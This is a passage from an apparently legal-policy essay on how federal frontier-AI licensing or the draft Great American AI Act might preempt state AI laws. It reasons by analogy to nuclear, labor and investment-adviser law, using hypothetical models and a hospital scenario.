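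The case favors the states on model B. If the federal agency has no authority over models below the trigger, B is in much the same position as ore in the ground. Gorsuch and Ginsburg found it hard to see why federal law would displace state rules on an activity that Congress had not regulated. Gorsuch added that the company's theory would probably have left neither level of government able to control the special dangers of uranium mining, and he doubted that Congress had intended this. A preemption claim by B's developer would create a similar gap.

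Model A is a harder case if the license applies only to release, as the MONITOR Act's would. A state might try to regulate A's training, arguing that training comes before the federal scheme begins. But Virginia's mining ban did not change how anyone ran a mill. As Ginsburg noted, companies could still have milled North Carolina ore in Virginia under the same federal rules. A state training standard, by contrast, would shape the model that federal officials later examined, so it would be closer to Washington's tanker design rules in *Ray*. State limits on a data center's water use would be easier to defend, even if some legislators voted for them because they feared AI. Those limits would be at serious risk only under the dissent's approach, and even then a challenger would have to show that they in effect regulated the models' safety.

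In case C, the rule requiring a doctor to review the model's advice concerns medical practice, which the license does not cover. Suppose the state instead barred hospitals from using any frontier model that had not passed a state safety test. The rule would formally regulate hospitals, but developers would have to pass the test or lose those customers. The dissent relied on a precedent with similar facts, *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Court unanimously struck down California's attempt to control slaughterhouses by restricting the sale of their meat. The federal meat statute had an express preemption clause, so the case is not a direct guide to a license that does not mention state law, but it shows how a rule aimed at users can still enter a field that covers producers.

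### Safety, economics and damages

The purpose of a state law mattered more in *Pacific Gas* because the law concerned reactors. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. Spent fuel was piling up in pools at the reactors, and it might leak. A plant might also run out of storage space and have to shut down, which made nuclear power a risky investment.

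Two utilities sued, arguing that the federal government was the only regulator of all nuclear matters. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the federal field covers radiological safety, while states decide whether they need another power plant and whether its electricity is worth the cost. The Court accepted California's statement that the moratorium was an economic measure and upheld it. It also found no conflict with federal law, because a federal reactor license allows a utility to build but does not require it to. If the moratorium had been based on fear of radiation, the same text would have fallen within the field reserved to the federal government.

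A state law can be preempted even if its purpose is sincerely economic. In *English v. General Electric*, the whistleblower case, the Supreme Court asked whether safety concerns had motivated the state law and whether the law had a direct and substantial effect on the safety decisions of the people who build and run nuclear facilities. English's claim for emotional distress passed both tests. A state law that in practice forced an owner to change a reactor's design might fail the second.

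A field defined by purpose would put the three existing state laws on frontier AI at risk of preemption. California could hardly call SB 53 an economic measure, since the statute is about catastrophic risk. The separate state safety review in case A would be preempted for the same reason, but a rule making A's developer pay for the power lines to its data center would probably survive. The result in case B depends on whether the field is limited to licensed activities, as Ginsburg's definition would require. Under that definition, a state could test B for dangerous abilities even though it shared the federal agency's purpose.

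Courts might not use a purpose test at all. Section 274 preserves state power to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards", and this wording led the Court to ask about purpose in nuclear cases. Gorsuch noted that most other modern field preemption cases have looked at what the state did. A frontier license without similar wording would give courts less reason to examine motives. Congress would also have trouble choosing the wording, because "AI safety" covers many hazards rather than a single one like radiation. A doctor's review rule is a safety measure, but its purpose is to catch bad medical advice, not to prevent a biological attack. If a statute preserved state laws for all purposes "other than AI safety", nobody could be sure whether it preserved the rule in case C.

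Lawsuits for damages are subject to a separate limit. Plutonium contaminated Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at a federally licensed Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma, and her estate sued the company under state law. The jury awarded compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp*. An appeals court threw out the punitive award as preempted. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 5–4, according to ELR's environmental law digest entry, *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp* (1984).

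The Supreme Court's decision in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* is surprising because punitive damages exist to punish and deter. Oklahoma could not set safety rules for the plant, but a jury could still impose a large penalty under state law for running it dangerously. The majority relied on the history of the Price-Anderson Act, a federal scheme for covering nuclear operators' liabilities. When Congress passed the Act, it assumed that injured people could sue under state law, even though it knew that only the federal regulator could set safety standards. The Court therefore applied conflict preemption to damages for radiation injuries, which leaves state remedies in place unless they cannot be reconciled with federal law.

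*Silkwood* strongly supports keeping ordinary malpractice law for the hospital in case C, since the hospital does not even hold a license. It also helps anyone injured by model A who sues its developer. But a court would want some evidence that Congress expected such suits to continue, and the clearest would be a savings clause for state tort law. Without one, the developer could argue that *Silkwood* depended on the Price-Anderson Act and that the frontier statute has nothing like it.

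### Material defined by its origin

Section 274 also lets states take over regulation of byproduct material, with no critical-mass limit. The core definition, as outlined in ELR's *Atomic Energy Act (including the Price-Anderson Act)*, covers any radioactive material, other than special nuclear material, that comes from producing or using special nuclear material or becomes radioactive through exposure to that process. Congress later added other materials, including mill tailings.

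The core definition of byproduct material depends on where a material came from, not on its quantity or how dangerous it is. Even a small amount of metal that becomes radioactive inside a reactor is byproduct material, while equally radioactive metal with a different origin would not meet this part of the definition.

Congress could also define a class of AI models by origin, for example by covering any model trained on the outputs of a licensed one. That would include distilled models far below the compute trigger, but it would not include model B, however capable, if B's developer had trained it independently. The definition would also need a clear end point. If it covered everything model A produced, the hospital's AI-written patient notes would be federally regulated material, which Congress presumably would not want. Limiting the definition to models would exclude the hospital, unless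 it trained its own model on A's outputs.

### Why grams are a better threshold than operations

The amount of plutonium that makes a critical mass depends on its shape and surroundings, but physics fixes that amount for any given arrangement. Regulators last amended the critical-mass section in 1965, and 200 grams of plutonium still cannot sustain a chain reaction. Training compute has no fixed relationship to danger, as models A and B show.

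This matters for preemption as well as for safety. A state that accepts responsibility for small quantities of plutonium can predict the risk it is taking on. If a federal agency gave states responsibility for all models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, threshold drift would make that group more dangerous each year without any new agreement. A state program that was adequate when the governor certified it might soon be unable to test the models it was responsible for. The agency could lower the threshold to take back the strongest models, but each time it did, developers would move from state to federal regulators.

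Location is another difficulty. A section 274 agreement covers materials "within the State", and plutonium can be in only one state at a time, but a developer can offer the same model in all fifty at once. If forty states signed agreements, model B's developer could face forty safety regulators, while a plutonium laboratory on a single site would face one. This strengthens the policy case for federal control of smaller models, but it does not show that Congress has chosen it.

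Nuclear law also had a different starting point. The federal government owned the technology before it allowed anyone else to use it, so it made sense to treat later state authority over nuclear materials as a federal grant. But states were already regulating frontier models before Congress passed any licensing law. A court should therefore be slow to infer from the nuclear cases that states need federal permission to regulate a model below the threshold, unless the new statute gives a federal agency authority over that model too.

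### Nuclear secrets in AI models

The Atomic Energy Act may also apply to AI directly. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that it could displace some state rules on AI's nuclear risks even if Congress never creates a frontier license. Under the Act, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as anyone creates it, even without access to classified documents. Sharing it is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that others will use it to do so.

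Zhang and Henderson's main example is a 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used public sources and interviews, but the government argued that the danger lay in putting the ideas together. A federal court temporarily blocked publication. Zhang and Henderson think a model that assembles bomb instructions from public material could break the same law. They add that if someone could extract such information from a model that anyone can download, its weights (the numbers that make up the model) might themselves count as secret.

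They then consider SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law. It would have made developers liable for mass casualties from weapons their models helped create, including nuclear ones. Because the Act already controls nuclear weapons information and, they write, has no savings clause, the federal government may have exclusive authority over this risk.

The argument is plausible for rules about disclosing weapons information but weaker for liability. *Silkwood* let a jury punish a licensed plutonium plant despite exclusive federal control of nuclear safety, and an AI developer would need to explain why a suit over a nuclear attack should be treated differently. Section 274's savings clause preserves state regulation for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards, but it only limits the effect of that section and would not necessarily save a state rule from the Act's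 separate secrecy provisions. *The Progressive* is also limited support, since Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that the ruling does not bind other courts.

If they are right, the preempted field would be narrow in subject but cover models of every size, because the secrecy provisions have no compute threshold. A state could not make the developer of either A or B publish detailed results on how well the model designs a bomb. It could still require tests of whether the model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A duty to publish a general plan for managing nuclear risks would also be fairly safe from preemption, especially under a law like SB 53 that allows redactions.

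## Labor disputes and investment advisers: two ways to divide authority by size

Nuclear law sets its thresholds in grams of material, while federal labor law and federal securities law use dollar amounts to determine which firms answer to a federal agency. Congress gave the labor agency authority over its whole field, and the agency then set its own threshold. For a time, the firms below it had no regulator. For investment advisers, Congress set the threshold itself and assigned the smaller firms to the states.

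### A manufacturer too small for the federal board

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects workers who organize and bargain collectively, and it prohibits unfair labor practices, such as firing someone for joining a union. Congress gave the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, power over unfair practices throughout interstate commerce, as far as the Constitution allows. The NLRB never used all of that power. At first it decided case by case which disputes to hear. In 1950 it published minimum standards for taking a case, mostly yearly dollar amounts of business across state lines, and in 1954 a sharply divided NLRB raised them.

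The U.S. Supreme Court's *Guss v. Utah Labor Relations Board* (1957) concerned an employer too small to meet the new standards. Guss ran a business in Salt Lake City that made specialized photographic equipment for the Air Force. It bought "a little less than $50,000" of materials from outside Utah and shipped the equipment to Air Force bases, all but one of them in other states. The United Steelworkers won an election there, the NLRB certified the union, and the union soon filed charges of unfair labor practices. The NLRB raised its standards on July 15, 1954, while the charges were pending. Six days later a regional official refused to proceed, calling the business "predominantly local in character". A Michigan Law Review note, *Labor Law*, explains more concretely that Guss did too little business to meet the new minimum.

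The union took much the same charges to Utah's labor board, which found that Guss had broken state law and ordered a remedy. Utah's highest court agreed, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed, 6–2. Everyone accepted that the NLRB could have taken the case, and that Utah could not have acted if the NLRB had taken it. The dispute was whether the NLRB's refusal restored the state's authority.

Chief Justice Warren's opinion relied on a clause Congress had added in 1947 that let the NLRB cede cases to a state agency by agreement, provided the state's law was consistent with the federal Act. Warren held that a state could acquire these cases only through such an agreement. Neither Utah nor any other state had one, because the clause's conditions had kept the NLRB from completing any.

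Utah warned that a ruling against it would create a vast no-man's-land where no agency or court could act. Guss warned that state authority would lead to confusion and conflicts with federal policy. Warren wrote that, unfortunately, both might be right, but that Congress had chosen uniformity and the Court had to respect its choice.

Justice Burton, dissenting with Justice Clark, thought the majority had misread a clause meant to encourage cooperation. The Act "empowered" the NLRB to prevent unfair practices but did not order it to take every case, and Burton saw no sign that Congress wanted to end the states' existing power over cases the Board turned down. His reading of the clause seems more natural, but the majority's shows a risk in drafting an AI statute. If Congress provided for agreements like the nuclear ones for smaller models, a court might treat an agreement as the only route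 to state authority, and the states could be worse off than if the statute had not mentioned them.

### The 1959 repair

Congress closed the gap two years later. Section 164(c) of title 29 of the U.S. Code lets the NLRB decline disputes involving a category of employers if it thinks the disputes' effect on commerce is too slight. State agencies and courts may then take those disputes. But the NLRB may not decline any dispute that it would have accepted under its standards of August 1, 1959.

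Under that last rule, the NLRB can lower its minimums and take more cases, but it cannot raise them above the 1959 level. Congress did not adjust that level for inflation, and consumer prices are now more than ten times as high as in 1959. The NLRB therefore has to accept disputes at businesses that would once have been far too small, and employers have moved from state to federal authority even though the minimums have not changed.

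According to FindLaw's text of *29 U.S.C. § 164*, states may take only disputes that the NLRB declines "pursuant to paragraph (1)", which means by a rule or decision about a category of employers. They may not take a case merely because it is stuck in a backlog.

*San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon*, also from 1959, is the leading precedent for disputes that the NLRB has not declined. It bars states from regulating conduct that the Act even arguably protects or prohibits. A state cannot add its own remedy for a federal violation, even if its rules are identical to the federal ones.

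### Two states try to replace an idle agency

The NLRB has five seats and needs three members to issue final decisions. In January 2025 President Trump removed Gwynne Wilcox, leaving two members. Regional staff could still investigate charges and run elections, but nobody could issue a final decision in a contested case.

New York responded that September with a law extending its labor statute to private employers covered by the federal Act. The law let the state board act unless the NLRB had successfully asserted jurisdiction through a federal court order. Ten days after the law was enacted, a union filed a state charge accusing Amazon of firing a union officer, Brima Sylla, from a Staten Island warehouse in retaliation for union work. Similar charges were already pending at the NLRB, and Amazon sued.

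In *Amazon.com Services LLC v. New York State Public Employment Relations Board* (2025), Judge Eric Komitee temporarily blocked the law. New York had argued that historically unique circumstances justified an exception to *Garmon*. Komitee replied that the Supreme Court had recognized no such exception, and that Congress, when it required the NLRB to have a quorum, must have expected the board to lack one from time to time. The NLRB regained its quorum less than a month later.

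In July 2026 Komitee struck the law down permanently. By then the Supreme Court had overturned the precedent that protected members of independent agencies from removal without cause, and New York argued that this undermined the case for leaving labor disputes to the NLRB alone. Komitee answered that only Congress or the Supreme Court could act on that argument, and noted that Congress had changed federal law in 1959 and could do so again. New York has accepted the judgment as binding on everyone, so the NLRB dropped its own suit against the state.

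California's law, AB 288, was more carefully drafted. It let workers go to the state labor board only under listed conditions, and in December 2025 a federal judge in the Eastern District of California considered each condition separately in *National Labor Relations Board v. State of California* (2025).

| Condition for going to the state board | Preliminary ruling |
|---|---|
| The NLRB lacks a quorum | Blocked |
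| The NLRB has lost its independence | Blocked |
| A case has been pending too long, usually more than six months | Blocked |
| The worker has lost coverage under the federal Act | Allowed |
| A court has stopped the NLRB from processing the case | Allowed |
| The NLRB has expressly ceded the case | Allowed |

The judge acknowledged that delays harm workers, but noted that the Act sets no deadlines and that a slow agency still has authority over its cases. AB 288 also let the state board keep a case after the NLRB was functioning again, and did not require the state board to follow federal precedent. This made conflict between the two boards more likely.

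The ruling on court-ordered stoppages is harder to reconcile with *Guss*. The judge reasoned that if a court had stopped the NLRB, the state board had nobody to conflict with, but the same was true in *Guss*. The best distinction is that the NLRB chose not to hear *Guss*, whereas an agency under a court order has no choice. Komitee refused to save New York's law in a similar way, though mainly because doing so would have meant rewriting it. The NLRB has since asked the California court to block that state's law permanently, according to Law360's *NLRB Seeks To Permanently Block Calif. Fill-In Law*.

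A frontier licensing agency could also lose its quorum or fall years behind. Workers go unprotected while the NLRB is idle, but model A's developer could not release the model until the licensing agency acted. A gap in protection would open only after release, if the agency stopped following up on reports of dangerous incidents. If the statute had made that work exclusively federal, the labor rulings suggest that a state could not take it over just because the agency was neglecting it. But those rulings are trial court decisions applying precedents specific to labor law, so a court in an AI case could find them unpersuasive.

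### Advisers on both sides of a line drawn by Congress

Investment advisers are paid to manage other people's money or advise on it. Until 1996, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the states could both regulate any adviser. Congress then divided the industry by assets under management, as NASAA, the association of state securities regulators, recounts in *The IA Switch* (2013). With some exceptions, the states took firms managing up to $25 million and the SEC took the larger ones.

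The size threshold divides licensing and routine supervision between the SEC and the states, so a state cannot require a firm registered with the SEC to obtain a state license as well. But Congress expressly preserved the states' power to investigate and sue advisers of any size for fraud or deceit, and the SEC can pursue fraud by small advisers that it does not register.

Congress also avoided a regulatory gap by making the SEC responsible for investment advisers whose home states do not supervise them. When the size threshold later changed, mid-sized advisers in New York and Wyoming stayed under SEC supervision because those states did not examine advisers.

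The line moved after the 2008 financial crisis. Bernard Madoff's fraud had drawn attention to how rarely the SEC examined the advisers it registered, and state regulators lobbied to oversee more of those advisers. All fifty states signed an agreement to share staff and other resources if some struggled with the extra work. In 2010 Congress raised the line to $100 million. The SEC's *Rules Implementing Amendments to the Investment Advisers Act of 1940* (2011) describes the change as giving the states primary responsibility for advisers with between $25 million and $100 million under management.

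Fewer firms moved to state registration than regulators had predicted. When state regulators settled on the $100 million figure, they estimated that up to 4,000 firms would be eligible, and NASAA later forecast about 3,200. Seward & Kissel (2012), a law firm, counted more than 2,300 that October, while NASAA put the final number at more than 2,100. *Raising the Bar*, by the law firm Proskauer, gives more than 3,000, probably because it counts every firm that withdrew from SEC registration, including those that did not register with a state.

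These firms managed very little of the industry's money. If 2,300 firms had each managed the full $100 million, their total would have been $230 billion. That is less than half of one percent of the nearly $50 trillion that Seward & Kissel's figures imply was managed by advisers still registered with the SEC. Congress could therefore reduce the SEC's workload considerably and still leave nearly all of the assets under the agency's supervision.

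The $100 million threshold is now becoming outdated too. Proskauer reports that the number of advisers registered with the SEC has grown by about 45% since the last adjustment, and that SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda has questioned whether the threshold still reserves federal oversight for larger firms. The SEC can raise it by rule, although *Could Thousands of Investment Advisers Be Forced Back to State Registration?*, a law firm's article, says the agency has made no formal proposal. When officials raised the registration threshold, they left a related one unchanged. The SEC still defines a "small" adviser partly as one with less than $25 million, and the IAA, the advisers' trade association, calculates that only about 3% of SEC-registered advisers qualify.

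### A band to stop firms switching back and forth

The value of an adviser's assets changes with the market and as clients join and leave. With a single threshold of $100 million, a firm near it might change regulators every year. The SEC's *§ 275.203A–1* (2016) therefore lets a state-registered firm move to the SEC once it has $100 million, but does not require it to move until it reaches $110 million. Once registered with the SEC, the firm can stay until its assets fall below $90 million.

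Suppose a firm starts with a state regulator and never moves unless it must.

| Year | Assets | With a single line | With the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $96 million | State | State |
| 2 | $104 million | SEC | State |
| 3 | $97 million | State | State |
| 4 | $112 million | SEC | SEC |
| 5 | $95 million | State | SEC |
| 6 | $88 million | State | State |

The firm would change regulators four times with a single line but only twice with the band. With the band, its regulator in years 2 and 5 depends on its history as well as its size. Two firms with identical assets can therefore have different regulators, which is a minor drawback given the added stability.

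The firm's size matters only once a year, when it updates its public registration form, Form ADV. If the update shows that the firm must move to the SEC, it has 90 days to apply. If it has become too small for the SEC, it must withdraw within 180 days of the end of its fiscal year. Federal and state law both apply while the firm is registered with both regulators, so it remains regulated throughout the move.

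### How the two schemes differ

| | Labor disputes | Investment advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the line | The NLRB, which cannot raise it above its 1959 level | Congress; the SEC can raise it by rule |
| Who regulates below it | Nobody after *Guss*; the states since 1959 | The states, or the SEC if the home state does not supervise advisers |
| What states can do above it | Very little about conduct the Act covers | Investigate and sue for fraud |
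| What happens when it moves | In 1954, some firms lost their only regulator; now it can only move down, which takes disputes from the states | Firms change regulators after a transition period |
| How often someone measures size | When a dispute arises | Once a year |

The first row shows the most important difference for preemption. When the NLRB raised its minimums, it changed which cases it would hear but could not shrink the field Congress had already occupied. The size threshold for advisers is in the statute and divides the authority itself. A court deciding an adviser case can read in the statute who regulates a $60 million firm, whereas the justices in *Guss* had to infer who had authority from a clause about agreements.

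Timing also matters to the people a law protects. Guss's workers chose a union under federal supervision, then lost their federal remedy because the policy changed while they waited. An adviser's clients, by contrast, always have a regulator, and the firm knows months in advance when that regulator will change.

### Models A and B under each design

If a federal agency had authority over AI models of every size but chose to license only those above 10^26 operations, Model B would be in Guss's position. A state that tried to regulate it would probably lose in court, even though the agency had chosen not to license it.

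With a clause like section 164(c), the states could regulate model B once the agency had formally declined to do so. Model A would remain under exclusive federal authority, and a ratchet would stop the agency from later raising its line above A to save money. This would rule out the agency's easiest response to a growing number of large models, a problem Epoch AI has warned about.

Under the adviser design, Congress would set the threshold at 10^26 in the statute, give the agency sole power to license models above it, and leave those below to the states. A state could not put A through a separate safety review, but it could sue A's developer for fraud if the developer told customers that the model had passed a safety test it had failed. The state would find it harder to argue that selling an untested model is itself fraud, because that would in effect impose the review that the statute bars.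 The statute's text would make the state's authority over B clear.

Under an exception in the adviser rules, a small adviser that would otherwise have to register in 15 or more states may register with the SEC instead. Most small advisers have local clients and never qualify, but B's developer could offer its model online in all fifty states from the first day. If an AI statute copied the exception, nearly every commercial developer below the threshold could choose federal regulation, and the states would regulate only the developers that preferred state regulation.

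The division of authority over investment advisers also works well because the firms below the line, such as an adviser managing $60 million, hold so little of the money. Model B is as capable as Model A, so leaving it to the states would be like leaving them one of the country's largest advisers because it managed the same money with fewer staff.

### Why assets are easier to measure than training compute

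Most of the assets an adviser manages have a market price, and a separate bank or broker usually holds them and sends statements to the clients. An examiner can compare the adviser's figure with those records. This check can fail, as it did with Madoff, whose own firm held the accounts and invented the statements. But the SEC at least has a standard form, detailed instructions on what to count and an independent source to consult.

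The best records of training compute are usually in the developer's own logs. A cloud company may know how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but not how much of their capacity the training actually used. Suppose an outsider learns that a developer ran 30,000 chips for 90 days, and that each can perform at most 10^15 operations per second. Since 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds, the maximum is

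30,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^26 operations

Training runs fall well short of the maximum because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If this run used 35% of capacity, the total was about 8 × 10^25 and the model needs no license, but at 50% the total was about 1.2 × 10^26 and it needs one. A band like the SEC's, from 0.9 to 1.1 × 10^26, would be too narrow to include either total.

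A compute threshold also has to specify whose operations count. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and another downloads it and trains it further with 3 × 10^25. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but neither company used 10^26. Assets can move between investment advisers too, but the adviser receiving them can see how much it has received, whereas the second AI company may have to trust the first company's account of how many operations it used.

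Compute is simpler than an adviser's assets in one respect, because the operations used to train a particular model can only accumulate, whereas assets can fall. A model that crossed the threshold could never drop back below it, so the lower edge of a band would have no purpose for a single model. An annual check would be too slow, because a developer could train and release a model between filings. The agency would need an estimate of the operations before training began and a final count before release.

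## The Great American AI Act: separating development from deployment and use

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would put AI model development under federal control and leave deployment and use to the states. It would divide authority by stage of activity, whereas federal securities law assigns each investment adviser to a regulator mainly by size. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the bill as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026. Congress has not passed it, and Trahan has since put forward a successor, the FRONTIER Act.

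The draft would have licensed auditors rather than AI models, and would have required the largest frontier developers to hire these auditors, called independent verification organizations, twice a year. Because there would have been no federal approval for a state to contradict, *Ray*, the tanker case, would have been of little use to a developer, who would have relied instead on the draft's express preemption clause.

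### The clause and the laws it would displace

Section 121 would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does before deployment, such as setting training goals, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. Deployment means making the model available to use, copy or combine with other software. The clause would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

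The draft preserves laws of general applicability, common-law remedies (those created by courts, not statutes), and state laws on anything that happens once a model is deployed, including the "distribution, offering, or use" of products built on it. State attorneys general could also choose to receive developers' incident reports and sue to enforce the federal rules.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) divides the affected state laws into two groups. The draft would "federalize" California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would preempt California's AB 2013, which requires developers of every size to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. The bill itself does not distinguish between the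 two, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* pointed out, and in both cases the state could no longer enforce its own version.

Large developers would have a year to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, but section 121 has no delayed start, so California could lose the power to enforce SB 53's equivalent duty up to a year before the federal duty took effect. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the federal transparency and audit duties would expire after three years, so the federal duty to publish a plan might last only two.

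### Federal duties for a few developers, preemption for all

The draft's main safety duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $50 million in revenue the previous year. The duties to publish a risk plan and to hire auditors apply only above $500 million in revenue. Section 121 has no compute or revenue threshold.

| Developer's model and revenue | Federal frontier duties | State rules aimed at training |
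|---|---|---|
| Model A, $2 billion | Risk plan, transparency reports, incident reports, audits | Barred |
| Model A, $100 million | Transparency and incident reports | Barred |
| Model A, $40 million | None | Barred |
| Model B, any revenue | None | Barred |

In the last two rows, neither the federal government nor the states could require the developer to test its model for dangerous abilities, except under some other federal law or a general state law. This was partly deliberate, because Trahan's office wanted to spare smaller developers and objected that AB 2013 applied equally to startups, open-source developers and frontier companies.

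Under section 121, a court would not need to infer anything from federal silence about smaller models. The 10^26 trigger determines who has federal duties but does not affect the scope of the preempted field. Model B would fall within that field even though the federal government had no plan to examine it.

### Can Congress exclude the states where it regulates nothing?

Congress can regulate people and companies, but it cannot give orders to state legislatures. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule, known as the anticommandeering doctrine, to a federal law that prohibited states from authorizing sports betting. The provision required states to keep their own bans instead of making betting illegal under federal law, and the Court struck it down. The Court explained that a federal provision can preempt state law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution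 gives Congress and is best read as regulating private actors, not states.

Training AI models for a national market is well within Congress's power over interstate commerce, so a challenge to section 121 would focus on the second requirement. The draft clearly regulates model A's developer if its revenue is high enough. But it imposes no frontier duties on model B's developer, so a state could argue that, for models like B, section 121 only orders states not to legislate.

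The best reply comes from the Airline Deregulation Act, whose preemption clause is also worded as a ban on state laws. In *Murphy*, the Court treated that clause as valid because it gave airlines "a federal right to engage in certain conduct subject only to certain (federal) constraints". Riggs relies on this passage in *Moratoria After Murphy* to defend an earlier proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Section 121 could similarly give B's developer a right to train models free of state laws aimed at training, whereas the betting provision gave no private person a comparable right.

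A state could answer that airlines remained subject to federal rules, while B's developer would have no federal safety duties. Riggs points out that the Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause on the ground that the accompanying federal scheme was too thin. He also imagines a valid law that sets federal drug-labeling rules and displaces state ones. If Congress later repealed the federal rules but kept the preemption clause, the repeal would relieve drug companies of duties, and it is hard to see how that could turn the clause into an order to the states.

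Riggs has the better argument, and section 121 would probably survive. Congress could reduce the remaining risk by rewording the section as an immunity for developers, much as Riggs recommends for a moratorium.

If section 121 only gives developers a right, it cannot stop a legislature from voting. A state could probably pass a law on model training during the three years the clause is in force and have the law take effect when the clause expires.

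### What "specifically regulating" means

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) writes that no existing federal preemption clause uses the phrase "specifically regulating". He considers it narrower than "relating to" but broader than "expressly regulates", which in the federal spam email law covers only state laws that name the forbidden subject. He expects courts to look at how a state law works in practice, and to find it preempted if companies can realistically comply only by changing how they develop models.

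*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, argues that he overlooks the word "model". The draft defines a model as a set of numerical weights. A chatbot or hiring tool is a product built around those weights, so a state could still regulate it, even under a statute that calls the product's maker a "developer". Bullock thinks section 121 would almost certainly displace Colorado's SB 189, which covers automated tools used in important decisions about people. But most of the developers that SB 189 regulates do not train models. The reply accepts that section 121 would reach the three state frontier laws, parts of AB 2013 and some California privacy rules on training automated decision tools.

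The reply is convincing about Colorado, but it does not settle what happens when a state regulates a product and the company can comply only by changing the model's weights. The Future of Privacy Forum expects that laws on how companies offer chatbots will be easier to preserve than laws that require changes to training or testing before release.

The draft also leaves unclear whether internal use counts as deployment. Its general definition of "deploy" requires making a frontier model available to a third party, but the separate definition in section 121 does not mention third parties. If a company lets its own staff use an unreleased model for research, a state could argue that deployment has begun and that state rules on internal use are valid. The company would reply that a model that hasn't left the laboratory is still in development.

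### Watermarks, retraining and hospital sales

A company can usually add a watermark with separate software after a model has produced an image. A duty to do so regulates the service the company offers, so the draft's text appears to leave most of SB 942 in force. Trahan's office did not specify which part it thought the draft would displace. The duty is harder to classify when anyone can download the model, because a user can switch off separate watermarking software. A more durable watermark might have to be trained into the weights, and a state law that required this would regulate development.

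Suppose a chatbot has encouraged self-harm, and a state statute requires its developer to retrain the model. The harm happened after deployment, which favors the state. But retraining changes the weights, and under the draft's definition a new set of weights is arguably a new model, not yet deployed. The developer could therefore argue that the statute regulates the new model's development. The state would have a stronger case if it prohibited the company from offering the chatbot to children until the chatbot was safe for them, and let the company choose among retraining, output filters and age checks.

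Many child-safety laws already leave companies that choice. Bullock thinks the Act might displace Idaho's chatbot law because companies may be able to meet some of the law's duties only through training. *A Missing Word* replies that operators can comply through disclosures, crisis protocols, filters and parental controls, and that the law expressly protects model developers from liability for violations by other companies that run chatbots. If that description is right, the Act should not displace the Idaho law.

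In case C, a state bans the sale of model A to hospitals unless an auditor has approved how its developer trained and tested it. Bullock cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, where the Supreme Court found that California's ban on meat sales "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". The hospital ban would likewise be a command to A's developer, and the draft's definition of development includes testing before release. The state could point out that the draft preserves laws on "offering, or use", but it would probably lose, because otherwise states could keep any training rule by making it a condition of sale.

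A state could still require each hospital to test A on its own patients' records before relying on it. The rule that a doctor must review A's advice would be even safer from federal preemption, because it regulates medical care and leaves the model unchanged.

The hospital's position would change if it fine-tuned A on its patient notes. The draft treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the resulting version. Section 121 would therefore displace a state rule specifically about how hospitals fine-tune medical AI, even though most people would think of the hospital as a user. A general medical privacy law could still restrict which notes the hospital used.

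### Lawsuits over defective design

A claim that a chatbot was defectively designed is about decisions made during development, but the injured person sues after deployment. *Kurns v. Railroad Friction Products* (2012) shows what could happen to such claims under a federal law that does not preserve them. George Corson developed a fatal cancer after years of working on locomotives with asbestos in their brakes. He sued the manufacturers under state law for defective design and failing to warn of the danger.

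The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted both claims. It had decided in 1926 that federal law occupied the field of locomotive equipment, including its design, construction and materials. Damages can pressure a manufacturer to change a design just as a regulation can, so the Court treated the lawsuit as state regulation of that equipment. All nine justices agreed that the design claim was preempted, but three would have allowed the warning claim.

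The manufacturers won even though the federal statute regulated only railroads when Corson was exposed. The Court defined the field by the equipment, regardless of which companies had federal duties. If a frontier license did not mention state law and a court decided that it occupied the field of AI model design, *Kurns* could defeat an injured person's lawsuit against model B's developer even though B needed no license. *Silkwood*, the plutonium case, supports allowing such a lawsuit, but it relied on evidence that Congress expected state lawsuits to continue.

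The Great American AI Act would largely avoid this problem because section 121 preserves common-law remedies. Trahan's office confirms that these include product liability claims. Some states have put their product liability law into statutes, which would have to qualify as laws of general applicability to be preserved. A new statute that made developers liable only for badly trained AI models would probably not qualify, and it would not be common law either.

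The draft restricts lawsuits against auditors more tightly. It gives licensed auditors immunity from state claims over catastrophic harm caused by models they have audited. The only exception is a federal claim for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

*Oneok v. Learjet* (2015) offers the states a helpful approach to such lawsuits. Buyers of natural gas accused pipeline companies of reporting false information to the publications that compiled price indexes. The false reports affected both retail prices, which were outside the federal field, and wholesale prices, which were inside it. The Supreme Court let the buyers' state antitrust claims proceed because it focused on what the state law aimed at. Antitrust law aims at anticompetitive conduct throughout the economy, not at wholesale gas rates. Justice Scalia, dissenting, would have focused on whether the conduct itself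 was federally regulated.

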